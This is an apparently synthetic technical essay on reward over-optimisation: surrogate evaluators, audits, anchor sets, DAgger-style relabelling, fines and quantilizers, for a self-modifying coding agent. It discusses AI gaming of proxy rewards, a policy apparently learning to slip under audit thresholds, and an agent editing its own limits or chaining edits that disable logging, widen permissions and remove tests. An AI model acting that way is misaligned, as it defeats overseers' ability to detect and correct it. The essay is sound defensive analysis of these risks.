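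The panel therefore rules out the narrowest explanation, that the writer learned the quirks of one reviewer's instructions. It can't rule out that the writer learned quirks the reviewers share. They have a lot in common, since all four run on GPT-5.5, as does the writer. Gao's team had the same difficulty with their gold model. No human expert read the papers.

One reviewer accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5%, so the average acceptance rate depends heavily on who is on the panel.

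Iacob and colleagues found direct signs of leniency in the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. It accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this in their own search, they collected the machine-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A candidate's score became

$$\tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac14 p_- + \tfrac14 r_P$$

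where $p_+$ is its accuracy on papers that people accepted, $p_-$ its accuracy on papers that people rejected, and $r_P$ the share of the collected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything gets only one half, the same as one that accepts everything.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of machine-written ones. It reached these similar rates partly by being stricter with both groups. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, down from 84% for the previous reviewer. The test set had 50 good and 50 bad papers, so these figures imply that it accepted 31 good papers and 1 bad one, while the previous reviewer accepted 38 and 4.

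Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked that. The correction also treats every machine-written paper in the collection as one that deserved rejection. This is a reasonable guess while machine writers are weak, but as they improve, more of those labels will be wrong, and the reviewer could learn to reject good papers because a machine wrote them.

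The gains in proof writing were small. Three automated graders scored proofs of 20 olympiad problems, giving each proof a mark out of 7. The best agent from the Red Queen search averaged 4.33, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a hand-built system, with standard errors of about 0.4. Excluding scores from the grader that evolved in the same search, the Red Queen agent averaged 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. When the search costs were more similar, another agent from the Red Queen search only tied with the agent from the fixed-evaluator search.

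All three graders gave full marks to 11 of the hand-built system's 20 proofs. For the best Red Queen agent, the grader from its own search gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the other two gave them to 8 and 9. That grader agreed with human marks better than the other two did, so its higher count may be right. But the same gap would appear if the agent had learned to satisfy its own grader, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

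### Labels that don't come from the judge's scores

J-Zero, released in August 2026, has no anchor set. It tries to prevent drift by changing where the labels come from. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks that are meant to be hard, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. A reward model, the Judge, scores the answers and then trains on pairs that the system orders by how it produced them:

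- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, since only the Solver trains to answer well.
- An answer that the system assembles from solved subtasks counts as better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt. This borrows the idea behind iterated amplification.

The Judge's mistakes can't affect these labels directly, but the labels can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues used an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to pick the better answer in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answer, because the Solver was still too weak to solve the subtasks. The Judge trains on equal numbers of both kinds, so only a little over half of its first labels were right by this measure. By the later rounds, the match was about 66% for the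 first kind and 70–80% for the second.

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while the version with a frozen Judge levelled off after three. With a 4-billion-parameter model, updating the Judge raised the final average by 1.7 points on benchmarks with checkable answers and by 4.4 points on open-ended ones. The gain on checkable answers is better evidence, because other language models graded the open-ended answers. On a separate benchmark for reward models, the Judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of that increase came from pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so the training seems to have reduced the Judge's bias towards polished writing.

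The method is less self-contained than the "zero" suggests, because the Judge starts as an existing reward model that others had trained on preference data. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop each method, which may inflate the final scores. A rule about how answers were produced could also introduce bias. If assembled answers tend to be longer, the Judge may learn to reward length, and every round would train it to do so again.

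Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, take a different approach to staleness. Their reward model, R2M, takes as input both the answer and the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations the policy computes while processing that answer. Because these states change as the policy changes, the method retrains a small part of R2M after every policy update. It trains on pairs of answers, treating the one R2M scored highest as better and the one it scored lowest as worse.

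Chu's team warned about this labelling rule, yet R2M's accuracy on a test set of labelled preferences rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The hidden states are a likely reason, since Huang and colleagues found that they correlate with human preferences, and a version that retrained on its own scores without them improved the policy much less. Choosing the highest and lowest scorers in a group also helps, because a large gap in scores is more likely to reflect a real difference.

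The test answers came from a standard dataset, so the result does not establish that R2M grades the trained policy's own answers more accurately. Huang and colleagues also present the higher rewards during training as a sign of progress, but this is weak evidence when the reward model is changing at the same time, as Sarr's toy world shows. Because the policy's activations now feed directly into its score, training could in principle produce activations that raise the score without improving the answer.

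### The limits of an anchor set

An anchor set can detect drift only on the kinds of case it contains. Suppose the company's anchor set has 200 routine changes, and an updated surrogate gives them the same scores as before but adds 5 points to any change that replaces the testing framework. The update passes because the anchor set contains no such change. In the Red Queen system, a challenger neither gains nor loses by being lenient on such cases. If the agent wrote the surrogate's updates and benefited from the scores, there would be pressure towards leniency on the kinds of case the anchor set lacks.

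In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues accept that the anchor limits the evaluator to what the anchor's cases can measure. They would like to use the anchor as a guardrail and add other objectives, such as the reward for rejecting papers that an old reviewer had accepted. Those objectives need separate justification, since by design the anchor set can't be used to confirm them.

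Reusing the anchor cases causes a different problem. Suppose 50 challengers would each agree with the engineer on 80% of possible cases, and the company tests them all on the same 100 anchor cases. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 89 on average, just by luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, with surrogates in place of changes. Testing the winner again on the same cases would only repeat the result. A later challenger that really agrees with the engineer 85% of the time would beat a score of 89 only about one time in ten. The company would therefore overestimate its current surrogate and reject most of the better ones.

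The cautious percentile doesn't solve this. It penalises candidates with few results, but when all of them have answered the same 100 cases, it ranks them the same way raw accuracy does. Iacob and colleagues note that if each selected candidate's bound fails with probability at most 5%, the bounds for $L$ selections all hold with probability at least $1 - 0.05L$. This formula guarantees nothing after 20 selections. When a candidate is picked for having the highest score, the chance that its bound is too high also exceeds 5%.

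The meta-agent never sees results on the anchor cases used for selection, so it can't write an evaluator to fit them. A separate test set is not used until the search is over. Information still leaks through selection, because a workspace that happens to do well on the anchor cases is more likely to have descendants.

Accuracy estimates improve only slowly as the anchor set grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, 100 randomly chosen cases give 95% confidence that the accuracy estimates for 1,000 surrogates are all within 0.23 of the true values, provided nobody used those cases to design the surrogates. On new cases of the same kind, a promoted surrogate could then be up to 0.46 less accurate than the one it replaced. With 10,000 cases, the possible loss falls to 0.05, but at an hour per verdict, one engineer would need about five years to label them.

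## Returning to the trusted evaluator: checks, new labels and their cost

An anchor set stays the same while the agent changes, so it contains no verdicts on behaviour that appeared after the company collected the set. The engineer can supply those verdicts for only about eight changes a day. How useful those eight hours are depends on which changes the engineer looks at and what the company does with the verdicts.

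### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar cases

The case for labelling the agent's current proposals is clearest in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of an expert driver, and it steers wrongly at one moment in a thousand on the parts of the road the expert used. The expert never drove close to the edge, so the recordings don't show how to get back from there. If a mistake takes the program to the edge, it may keep making mistakes until the run ends.

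Let $\epsilon$ be the program's error rate in the expert's situations and $T$ the number of steps in a run. At each step there is a chance of about $\epsilon$ that things start to go wrong, and this can spoil up to $T$ steps. Ross and Bagnell proved the corresponding bound:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1, $\hat\pi$ is the program, and $\pi^*$ is the expert. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound allows the program's expected total cost to exceed the expert's by up to 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the difference would be at most 0.1.

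Some problems come close to the bound. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite an example where each answer builds on the last, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same numbers, their formula gives 4.7 wrong answers out of 100.

More recordings of the expert would not help much, because they would cover the same stretches of road. The paper's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

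1. Train the program on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the program drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Training on extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. With DAgger, the program almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, and never after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a near-optimal planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained only on its play often got stuck against one. DAgger collected those situations, and the program learned to get out of them.

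With unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, DAgger produces at least one version with

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single rule of the allowed kind could achieve on all the situations the $N$ rounds visited. The number $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. If a mistake is beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

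### From steering to judging

A surrogate that approves an agent's changes to itself is in much the same position as the steering program. Each wrong approval alters the agent, and the altered agent may propose changes unlike any in the training data. The company should therefore let the surrogate work, see which proposals result, and ask the engineer about those.

Part of the guarantee carries over as well. The proof that some version has a low error rate on the cases it brings about does not depend on how those cases arise, so it would apply even to an agent that searches for the surrogate's errors. But the proof assumes that a single surrogate could do well on every case collected and that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true for deep networks. KataGo was still vulnerable after nine rounds of attack and repair. Nine rounds may have been too few, or perhaps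 no network of that type could learn to handle every attack.

The analogy is weakest on labelling effort. The kart expert labelled every image, while the engineer can label fewer than one change in a hundred. The number of rounds also grows with the number of decisions, $T$, so an agent that makes a thousand decisions might need on the order of a thousand rounds.

The company has some control over $u$. If it keeps every earlier version of the agent and notices a bad change within a day, it can undo the change and lose at most a day's work. A bad change that nobody notices stays in every later version.

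### One cycle

Most developers work in longer rounds, training against the surrogate for a while and then correcting it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, describe a cycle of this kind:

1. Train the policy on the surrogate's scores for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert score about 100 fresh outputs. If the expert's score has not clearly fallen, go back to step 1.
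3. If it has fallen, stop training and collect the expert's written feedback on outputs from the current policy.
4. Use the feedback to update the surrogate, test the new surrogate against other expert verdicts, and resume training.

In the code-review case, each check in step 2 would take the engineer twelve and a half working days, before the surrogate had learned anything. In the version of the experiment where the surrogate graded with a written rubric, each new rubric was based on only ten examples. Checks for over-optimisation and tests to choose between surrogates used most of the roughly 3,000 verdicts.

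Ye and Benton trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger language model served as the expert. When they trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 verdicts, the scores rose by 39 points on a 100-point scale for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each kind of surrogate recovered and how many fewer verdicts it needed.

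| How the surrogate learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (the expert only showed when to stop) | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on written feedback | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer verdicts | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more verdicts | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

These savings are large, but a twentieth of 100,000 verdicts would still take the engineer 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work. The evidence also comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

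Written feedback seems to be worth the extra effort. A surrogate trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, although it had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. The other surrogates also wrote a critique before giving a score, which may have helped by itself, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of written feedback.

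In another test, they trained new policies from scratch, each against a surrogate from a different round. The surrogates all agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the untrained policy's. Training against the first-round surrogate, which had been trained only on verdicts on the untrained policy's outputs, did not recover the full gain, but training against those from the next two rounds did. The later surrogates had also been trained on more verdicts, so this test can't separate the benefit of newer labels from that of more labels.

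### Repeated cycles

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling and training. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trusted evaluator was a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the trusted score collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed above zero at similar distances.

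This improvement appeared even when the surrogate was trained only on the latest round's comparisons, and that round had no more of them than the first, so it mattered which policy's outputs were labelled. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the surrogate's scores began to diverge from the gold model's again once the policy had moved well beyond the outputs in the training data.

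The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original version in each round. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score from the trusted evaluator never got above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement but did not fix the worst runs. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so they checked for it often.

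For a self-modifying agent, restarting means giving up every change it has made to itself. The company could limit this loss by going back to the original agent and using the updated surrogate to re-evaluate the old changes, which takes a second per change. But some later changes will depend on earlier ones that the surrogate rejects, so the company could not simply reinstall every change that passes.

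Engineers who evolved designs using approximate models had a similar practice long before language models. Jin and colleagues call it *evolution control*. The search mostly uses the approximate model, but the engineers run the full simulation on some candidates in every generation, or on all candidates in some generations, and refit the approximate model to the results. If a generation has 100 candidate shapes and each simulation takes ten hours, simulating ten of them takes 100 hours instead of 1,000. When the search settles on a false optimum, one full simulation there reveals the error, and refitting lowers the approximate model's score for that design. The full simulation gives the same answer however many times it is run, so this works more smoothly than it would with an engineer as the evaluator.

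### How many audits it takes

Fresh verdicts can also tell the company how many bad changes the surrogate lets through. Suppose 2% of the accepted changes are bad and the engineer audits $n$ of them at random. The probability that the audits include no bad change is

$$0.98^n$$

If 2% of changes are bad, there is a 13% chance that 100 audits will find none of them, so a company could spend twelve and a half working days auditing and still miss the problem. A 95% chance of finding at least one bad change requires 149 audits. In general, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the share of bad changes.

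| Share of accepted changes that are bad | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4 |
| 2% | 149 | 19 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 75 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 374 |

If the company accepts 500 changes a day, it will have accepted about 9,300 by the time the engineer finishes 149 audits. About 186 of the accepted changes will be bad, and the engineer will have seen about three of them. Audits at this rate can reveal a problem but not remove it, so when the engineer finds a bad change, the company has to look for similar ones and correct the surrogate.

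Changes to the agent itself deserve a larger share of the engineer's time, because a bad one affects later proposals. If the agent makes only four such changes a day, the engineer can review all of them before they take effect and spend the other four hours auditing a random sample of ordinary changes.

### Which changes to audit

Random audits can be inefficient when errors are concentrated in a few places. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 accepted changes are bad. Eleven use a trick the surrogate overrates, which puts them among the 100 highest-scoring changes. Three are among the 100 changes the surrogate is least certain about, perhaps because several copies of it disagree. The other six are scattered among the remaining 800. The engineer has a week, which is enough for 40 audits.

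| Where the 40 audits come from | Bad changes found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes | 0.8 | 44% |
| The 100 least certain | 1.2 | 21% |
| The 100 highest scores | 4.4 | 0.2% |

High-score sampling works best here because the agent has already learned a trick, and tricks that raise the score tend to appear near the top. It also checks the behaviour that further training will encourage. Uncertainty sampling is a poor way to find a trick that every copy of the surrogate rates highly. But if the agent hasn't yet found a trick, the top 100 may contain no more errors than any other 100.

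Only the random sample gives a direct estimate of the overall share of bad changes. An estimate from the highest-scoring changes would be 11%, when the true figure is 2%. A company that wants both to find errors and to know how common they are should split its audits between the highest-scoring changes and a random sample.

Ye and Benton tested whether the choice of examples matters when updating a surrogate. They picked examples at random, by how much the surrogate's repeated grades of the same example varied, or by how far it disagreed with the expert. None of these methods produced a surrogate that agreed better with the expert. The test was small, since each surrogate's prompt held only five to ten examples from a pool of about 100. Choosing by disagreement saves no expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

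### Audits with fines

Audits can also affect the reward directly. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the idea from tax enforcement. They call the part of the proxy score that exceeds the trusted score *rent*, and they fine the policy when an audit finds too much of it. An unaudited answer earns its proxy score $S$. An audited one earns

$$T - F \cdot \max(0,\; S - T - \tau)$$

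where $T$ is now the trusted score, $F$ the size of the fine and $\tau$ a tolerance. The trusted evaluator was the average of two large reward models, and the policy had 1.7 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested whether rare, large fines deter as well as frequent, small ones by varying the audit rate and the fine together so that their product stayed at 1. An economist might expect a 2% chance of a fine of 50 to deter as well as a 20% chance of a fine of 5, since the average fine is the same. Two other language models judged the results because the audits had made the gold score part of the training target. The table shows how often these judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those it gave before training.

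| Audits | Fine | Preferred after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of answers | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% of answers | None | 68.0% |
| Every answer | None | 75.7% |

With the average fine fixed, each tenfold increase in the audit rate added 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, heavy fines hardly helped. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few answers with enormous fines can dominate a training update. They also think most of the benefit comes from deterrence, since audits without fines helped much less. The deterrence explanation is plausible, but each partial audit had only three runs, and results at the 5% rate varied by about two points between runs.

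The "frequent" audits in these runs required far more verdicts than the engineer could give. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, so auditing 20% of them took more than 61,000 verdicts, which would be about thirty years of work at an hour each. Even auditing 2% would take three years. A company could audit at these rates only if its trusted evaluator were a large model or a fairly quick test run.

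They also tried auditing every answer that the surrogate scored much higher than a second surrogate from another model family did. This gave the best result of any partial scheme, 73.1%, but the number of audits was harder to control. The audits were meant to cover 5% of answers but covered 8.2%, because the two surrogates disagreed more as the policy changed. Per audit, they were about as effective as random ones. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the disagreement threshold, as if the policy were learning to avoid audits. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference from random audits was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

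The same experiments tested whether building the agent and the surrogate from the same pretrained model is risky. Surrogates overrated answers from their own family by about 0.1 standard deviations more than answers from other families, but this advantage existed before any optimisation and did not grow much with it. At 4 nats, the share of the proxy gain that the gold model did not support was almost the same for related and unrelated pairs (difference 0.002, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.10).

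A fixed bonus of this kind would matter mainly when the surrogate compares the agent's proposals with changes written by people or by other models. The amount of training data mattered much more. In best-of-64 selection, the unsupported share fell from 42% for surrogates trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. All the surrogates learned from a balanced mix of answers from three model families, so a surrogate trained mainly on its own family's answers might behave differently.

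### When a better agent makes the audit worse

A company may have separate surrogates for separate requirements. Suppose one judges only whether a change is secure, while the engineer accepts a change only if it is both secure and useful. The company audits the security surrogate by comparing its scores with the engineer's overall verdicts on fresh proposals. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found that an audit like this can go wrong because the agent has improved.

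A common measure of such a surrogate is the *AUC*, which is the probability that it scores a random accepted change above a random rejected one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Let $q$ be the share of rejected changes that are secure but not useful. Then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the surrogate separates accepted changes from insecure ones, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it separates them from changes that are secure but useless.

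A perfect security surrogate has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$. It gives all secure changes the same score, so $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$ and the AUC is $1 - q/2$. If the agent often writes insecure code and $q$ is 0.16, the AUC is 0.92. Once the agent has learned to write secure code, nearly all rejected changes are secure but useless. If $q$ rises to 0.96, the AUC falls to 0.52, which is close to chance even though the surrogate is still perfect.

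Cieślak and Łubiński found almost exactly these figures with a surrogate that checked the format of answers to maths problems. As the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 42% to 98%, the surrogate's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still ranked correct answers above badly formatted ones 99.5% of the time.

The audit can also favour a worse surrogate. Suppose another surrogate has $A_{\text{own}} = 0.9$ because it misses some insecure changes, but $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.7$ because it has learned some signals of usefulness. It scores higher than the perfect surrogate whenever $q$ is above one third. At $q = 0.9$, it scores 0.72 and the perfect surrogate scores 0.55.

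The company might retrain the surrogate on the agent's latest proposals if its AUC is low. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with surrogates that checked whether signal-processing programs for heart recordings stayed within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. The table shows how well two types of surrogate, after retraining, recognised violations in the outputs of the original, untrained policy.

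| Training data for the update | Neural network | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs with overall verdicts | 0.883 | 0.567 |
| New outputs with verdicts on the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 |
| Same, plus outputs from the untrained policy | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The surrogates learned the wrong thing from overall verdicts. Updating them on correct verdicts about the limits could also fail, because the trained policy's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. With programs from another language model, updating on only these correct verdicts did almost no harm, but updating on overall verdicts still did similar damage. When a surrogate updated on overall verdicts filtered candidates for a best-of-16 choice, it also let through 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more violations.

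This qualifies the advice to label the current policy's cases. The company should add those labels to the old ones instead of replacing them, as DAgger does and which Wolf and colleagues found works best. Keeping old failures also saves time. With $q$ at 0.96, only one rejected change in 25 is insecure, so the engineer would need to examine about 750 rejected changes to collect 30 insecure ones, which would take 94 working days. If the company has kept 30 from earlier rounds, the surrogate can score them in half a minute. But old failures may be easier to recognise than new ones, so they can't fully replace fresh audits.

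The retraining result comes mainly from small models and a requirement a program can check exactly, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for a surrogate built on a language model. The engineer can also easily avoid the problem by recording separate verdicts on security and usefulness, which would add very little time to an hour's review.

### Mistakes the engineer would repeat

All of these methods bring the surrogate's scores closer to the engineer's, but they do not change the engineer's own error, $V - T$. That error also makes audits less effective. If the engineer recognises a bad change only half the time, the company needs 299 random audits instead of 149 for a 95% chance of identifying at least one bad change.

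The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of error because most of them used a reward model or language model in place of the trusted evaluator. Wang and colleagues compared their substitute with judges from other model families, which agreed with it on 85–86% of test pairs, but all of these models may share some mistakes.

Repeated relabelling could even hide the problem. Suppose 1% of accepted changes delete failing tests, which the engineer catches but the surrogate does not, and another 1% contain a slow memory leak that both miss. The engineer's audits find that 1% of accepted changes are bad. The company retrains the surrogate, which then rejects changes that delete tests but still gives leaking changes high scores. If further training doubles the share of leaking changes, 2% of accepted changes are still bad, but the engineer now finds none in the audits.

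## Limiting the search and making the surrogate cautious

A company can limit the damage even from a fault its engineer can't recognise, such as the slow memory leak, by restricting how far training moves the agent from its starting behaviour. It can also lower the surrogate's score wherever the surrogate may be wrong. Neither approach needs new verdicts while the agent trains. But both have settings, such as when to stop training or how much to lower uncertain scores, that are hard to choose without some trusted verdicts.

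### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest limit is to stop training early, but this can give up a lot of improvement. When Ye and Benton used the expert only to decide when to stop, their story-writing policy achieved 8% of the possible gain. A KL penalty has a similar effect, and in Gao's experiments it had no measurable benefit over stopping early.

In their newer audit experiments, Wang and colleagues trained policies without audits for 600 steps, using a penalty coefficient of 0.005. The trusted score rose and then levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in trusted score, depending on which models were paired. With a looser penalty of 0.001, the trusted score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05.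 Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, which is plausible, but the falls were all small and the team ran few tests at other settings.

The flat average also hid large changes in behaviour. The researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. Policies trained against one of the surrogates invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the other surrogate left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. A KL penalty penalises every kind of change to the policy, so it slows change without steering the agent away from bad behaviour.

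### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit with a firmer guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of possible actions, ranked by score, instead of taking the best one. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting agent proposes change $x$. The quantilizer's probabilities are

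$$Q(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}$$

for changes in the top fraction and zero for all others. Let $h(x)$ be any harm that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top}} \pi_0(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x} \pi_0(x)\,h(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]$$

The inequality holds because the second sum includes every term of the first, and its other terms can't be negative. With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times what the starting agent would cause. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or can detect it, so it covers the engineer's mistakes as well as the surrogate's.

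No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. All the harm might come from a single change, so a method that is safe for every possible $h$ can't make any change more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Within that cap, a method maximises the average score by giving the highest-scoring changes as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

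Best-of-100 has the same worst case. The chosen change is one of 100 drafts, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all 100. The table compares the two methods when proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution.

| | Random pick from the top 1% | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Largest possible increase in expected harm | 100 times | 100 times |
| Average proxy score | 2.67 | 2.51 |
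| Chance of a pick from below the top 1% | 0% | 37% |

The quantilizer's divergence is $\ln 100$, because it makes every change it can pick exactly 100 times as likely. For best-of-100, the divergence is $\ln 100 - 0.99$. The methods differ more when there are many drafts. With the earlier surrogate, which wrongly outputs 100 for one change in 10,000, choosing the highest score from 100,000 drafts was no better than choosing at random. A random pick from the top 1,000 of those drafts would have an expected trusted score of about 2.6, because only about ten of the 1,000 would be faulty.

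A KL limit is much weaker than a cap on each change, because it restricts only an average. If the starting agent produces a disaster in one of every million outputs, a policy 4.6 nats away could produce it in 38% of outputs. The quantilizer with the same divergence would produce it in at most one of every 10,000.

Training can exploit this weakness if the surrogate's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa's team proved that rare enough errors can then raise the average score by any amount while adding almost no divergence, so even a strict penalty on divergence does not prevent this.

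### Choosing the fraction

To choose $q$, let the harm be the amount by which the surrogate overrates a change, and let $k$ be its average over the starting agent's proposals. The average trusted score is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S] - \frac{k}{q}$$

The table uses $k = 0.02$ and standard normal proxy scores.

| Fraction sampled | Average proxy score | Largest possible overrating | Guaranteed trusted score |
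|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.4 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

The guarantee is best at around 5%. These are worst cases, in which all the overrated changes fall within the sampled fraction. To use the table, the company must estimate $k$ from trusted verdicts on unselected proposals, and it could easily miss the rare errors that matter most, such as the one-in-10,000 fault.

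Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, lets underrated changes offset overrated ones when calculating $k$, which weakens the guarantee. If the surrogate can underrate a change by up to $c$, the bound falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$, or $99c$ for $q = 0.01$. Without a limit on underrating, only copying the starting behaviour has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned its proxy score by leaning forward, while the real goal was to stay up and travel far. The quantilizers learned to copy the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they beat the agents trained to maximise the proxy. Compared with copying all the demonstrations, they were clearly better only on the hopping robot, at $q = 0.01$, and somewhat worse on the other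 two tasks. The theory guaranteed their performance only in a pinball game, one of the two tasks where they did worse than copying all the demonstrations. These were small experiments, and the networks only approximated true quantilizers, but the results give little reason to expect a large gain over imitation.

The cap also applies to good changes. If the starting agent proposes a very good redesign once in a million proposals, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose it at most once in 10,000 times. It will never choose a redesign that the starting agent would never propose.

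### Limits that reset every round

A self-modifying agent can get past such a limit if the company measures each round's limit from the latest version. The top 1% of the top 1% is the top 0.01%, so after three rounds expected harm could be a million times its original level. Under a KL limit, the total divergence can grow even faster. If each round moves a normal distribution by one standard deviation in the same direction, each version is 0.5 nats from the previous one, and after ten rounds the agent is 50 nats from the original.

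If harms added up across rounds and no round affected another, total expected harm would stay within 100 times its original level. But some harms come from combinations. Suppose one edit turns off logging, another widens the agent's permissions and a third removes a test. If the starting agent makes each edit independently with a probability of 1%, it makes all three one time in a million. If each edit ranks in the top 1% in its round, a quantilizer could make all three every time. MIRI notes that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

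The company could instead set one limit for the whole sequence, measured from the original agent. To keep the cap at 100 over ten edits, it would have to pick each edit from the top 63% of candidates, since $0.63^{10}$ is about 0.01. If scores are normally distributed, the ten edits would gain 6 standard deviations of proxy score in total, compared with 27 if each came from the top 1%. That is a large loss for a system meant to improve over many rounds.

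The agent could also edit the limit. MIRI discusses a related worry, that an agent told to do well enough might build another agent that maximises. A quantilizer can avoid this if the starting behaviour almost never includes such a step. That condition seems doubtful for a coding agent, because "Draft more candidates and keep the best" is an ordinary suggestion for improving a selection script. The script that enforces the limit should therefore be somewhere the agent can't edit.

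### Several surrogates instead of one

Cautious scoring changes the score and leaves the search as it is. One way to make scoring cautious is to train several surrogates and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The table shows how five surrogates might score three changes, and the results of combining those scores in different ways.

| | Routine change | Unfamiliar change | Shared mistake |
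|---|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0.5, 1.0, 3.5, 4.0, 6.0 | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The minimum and the penalised mean both rank the routine change above the unfamiliar one. None of these rules helps when all five surrogates make the same mistake.

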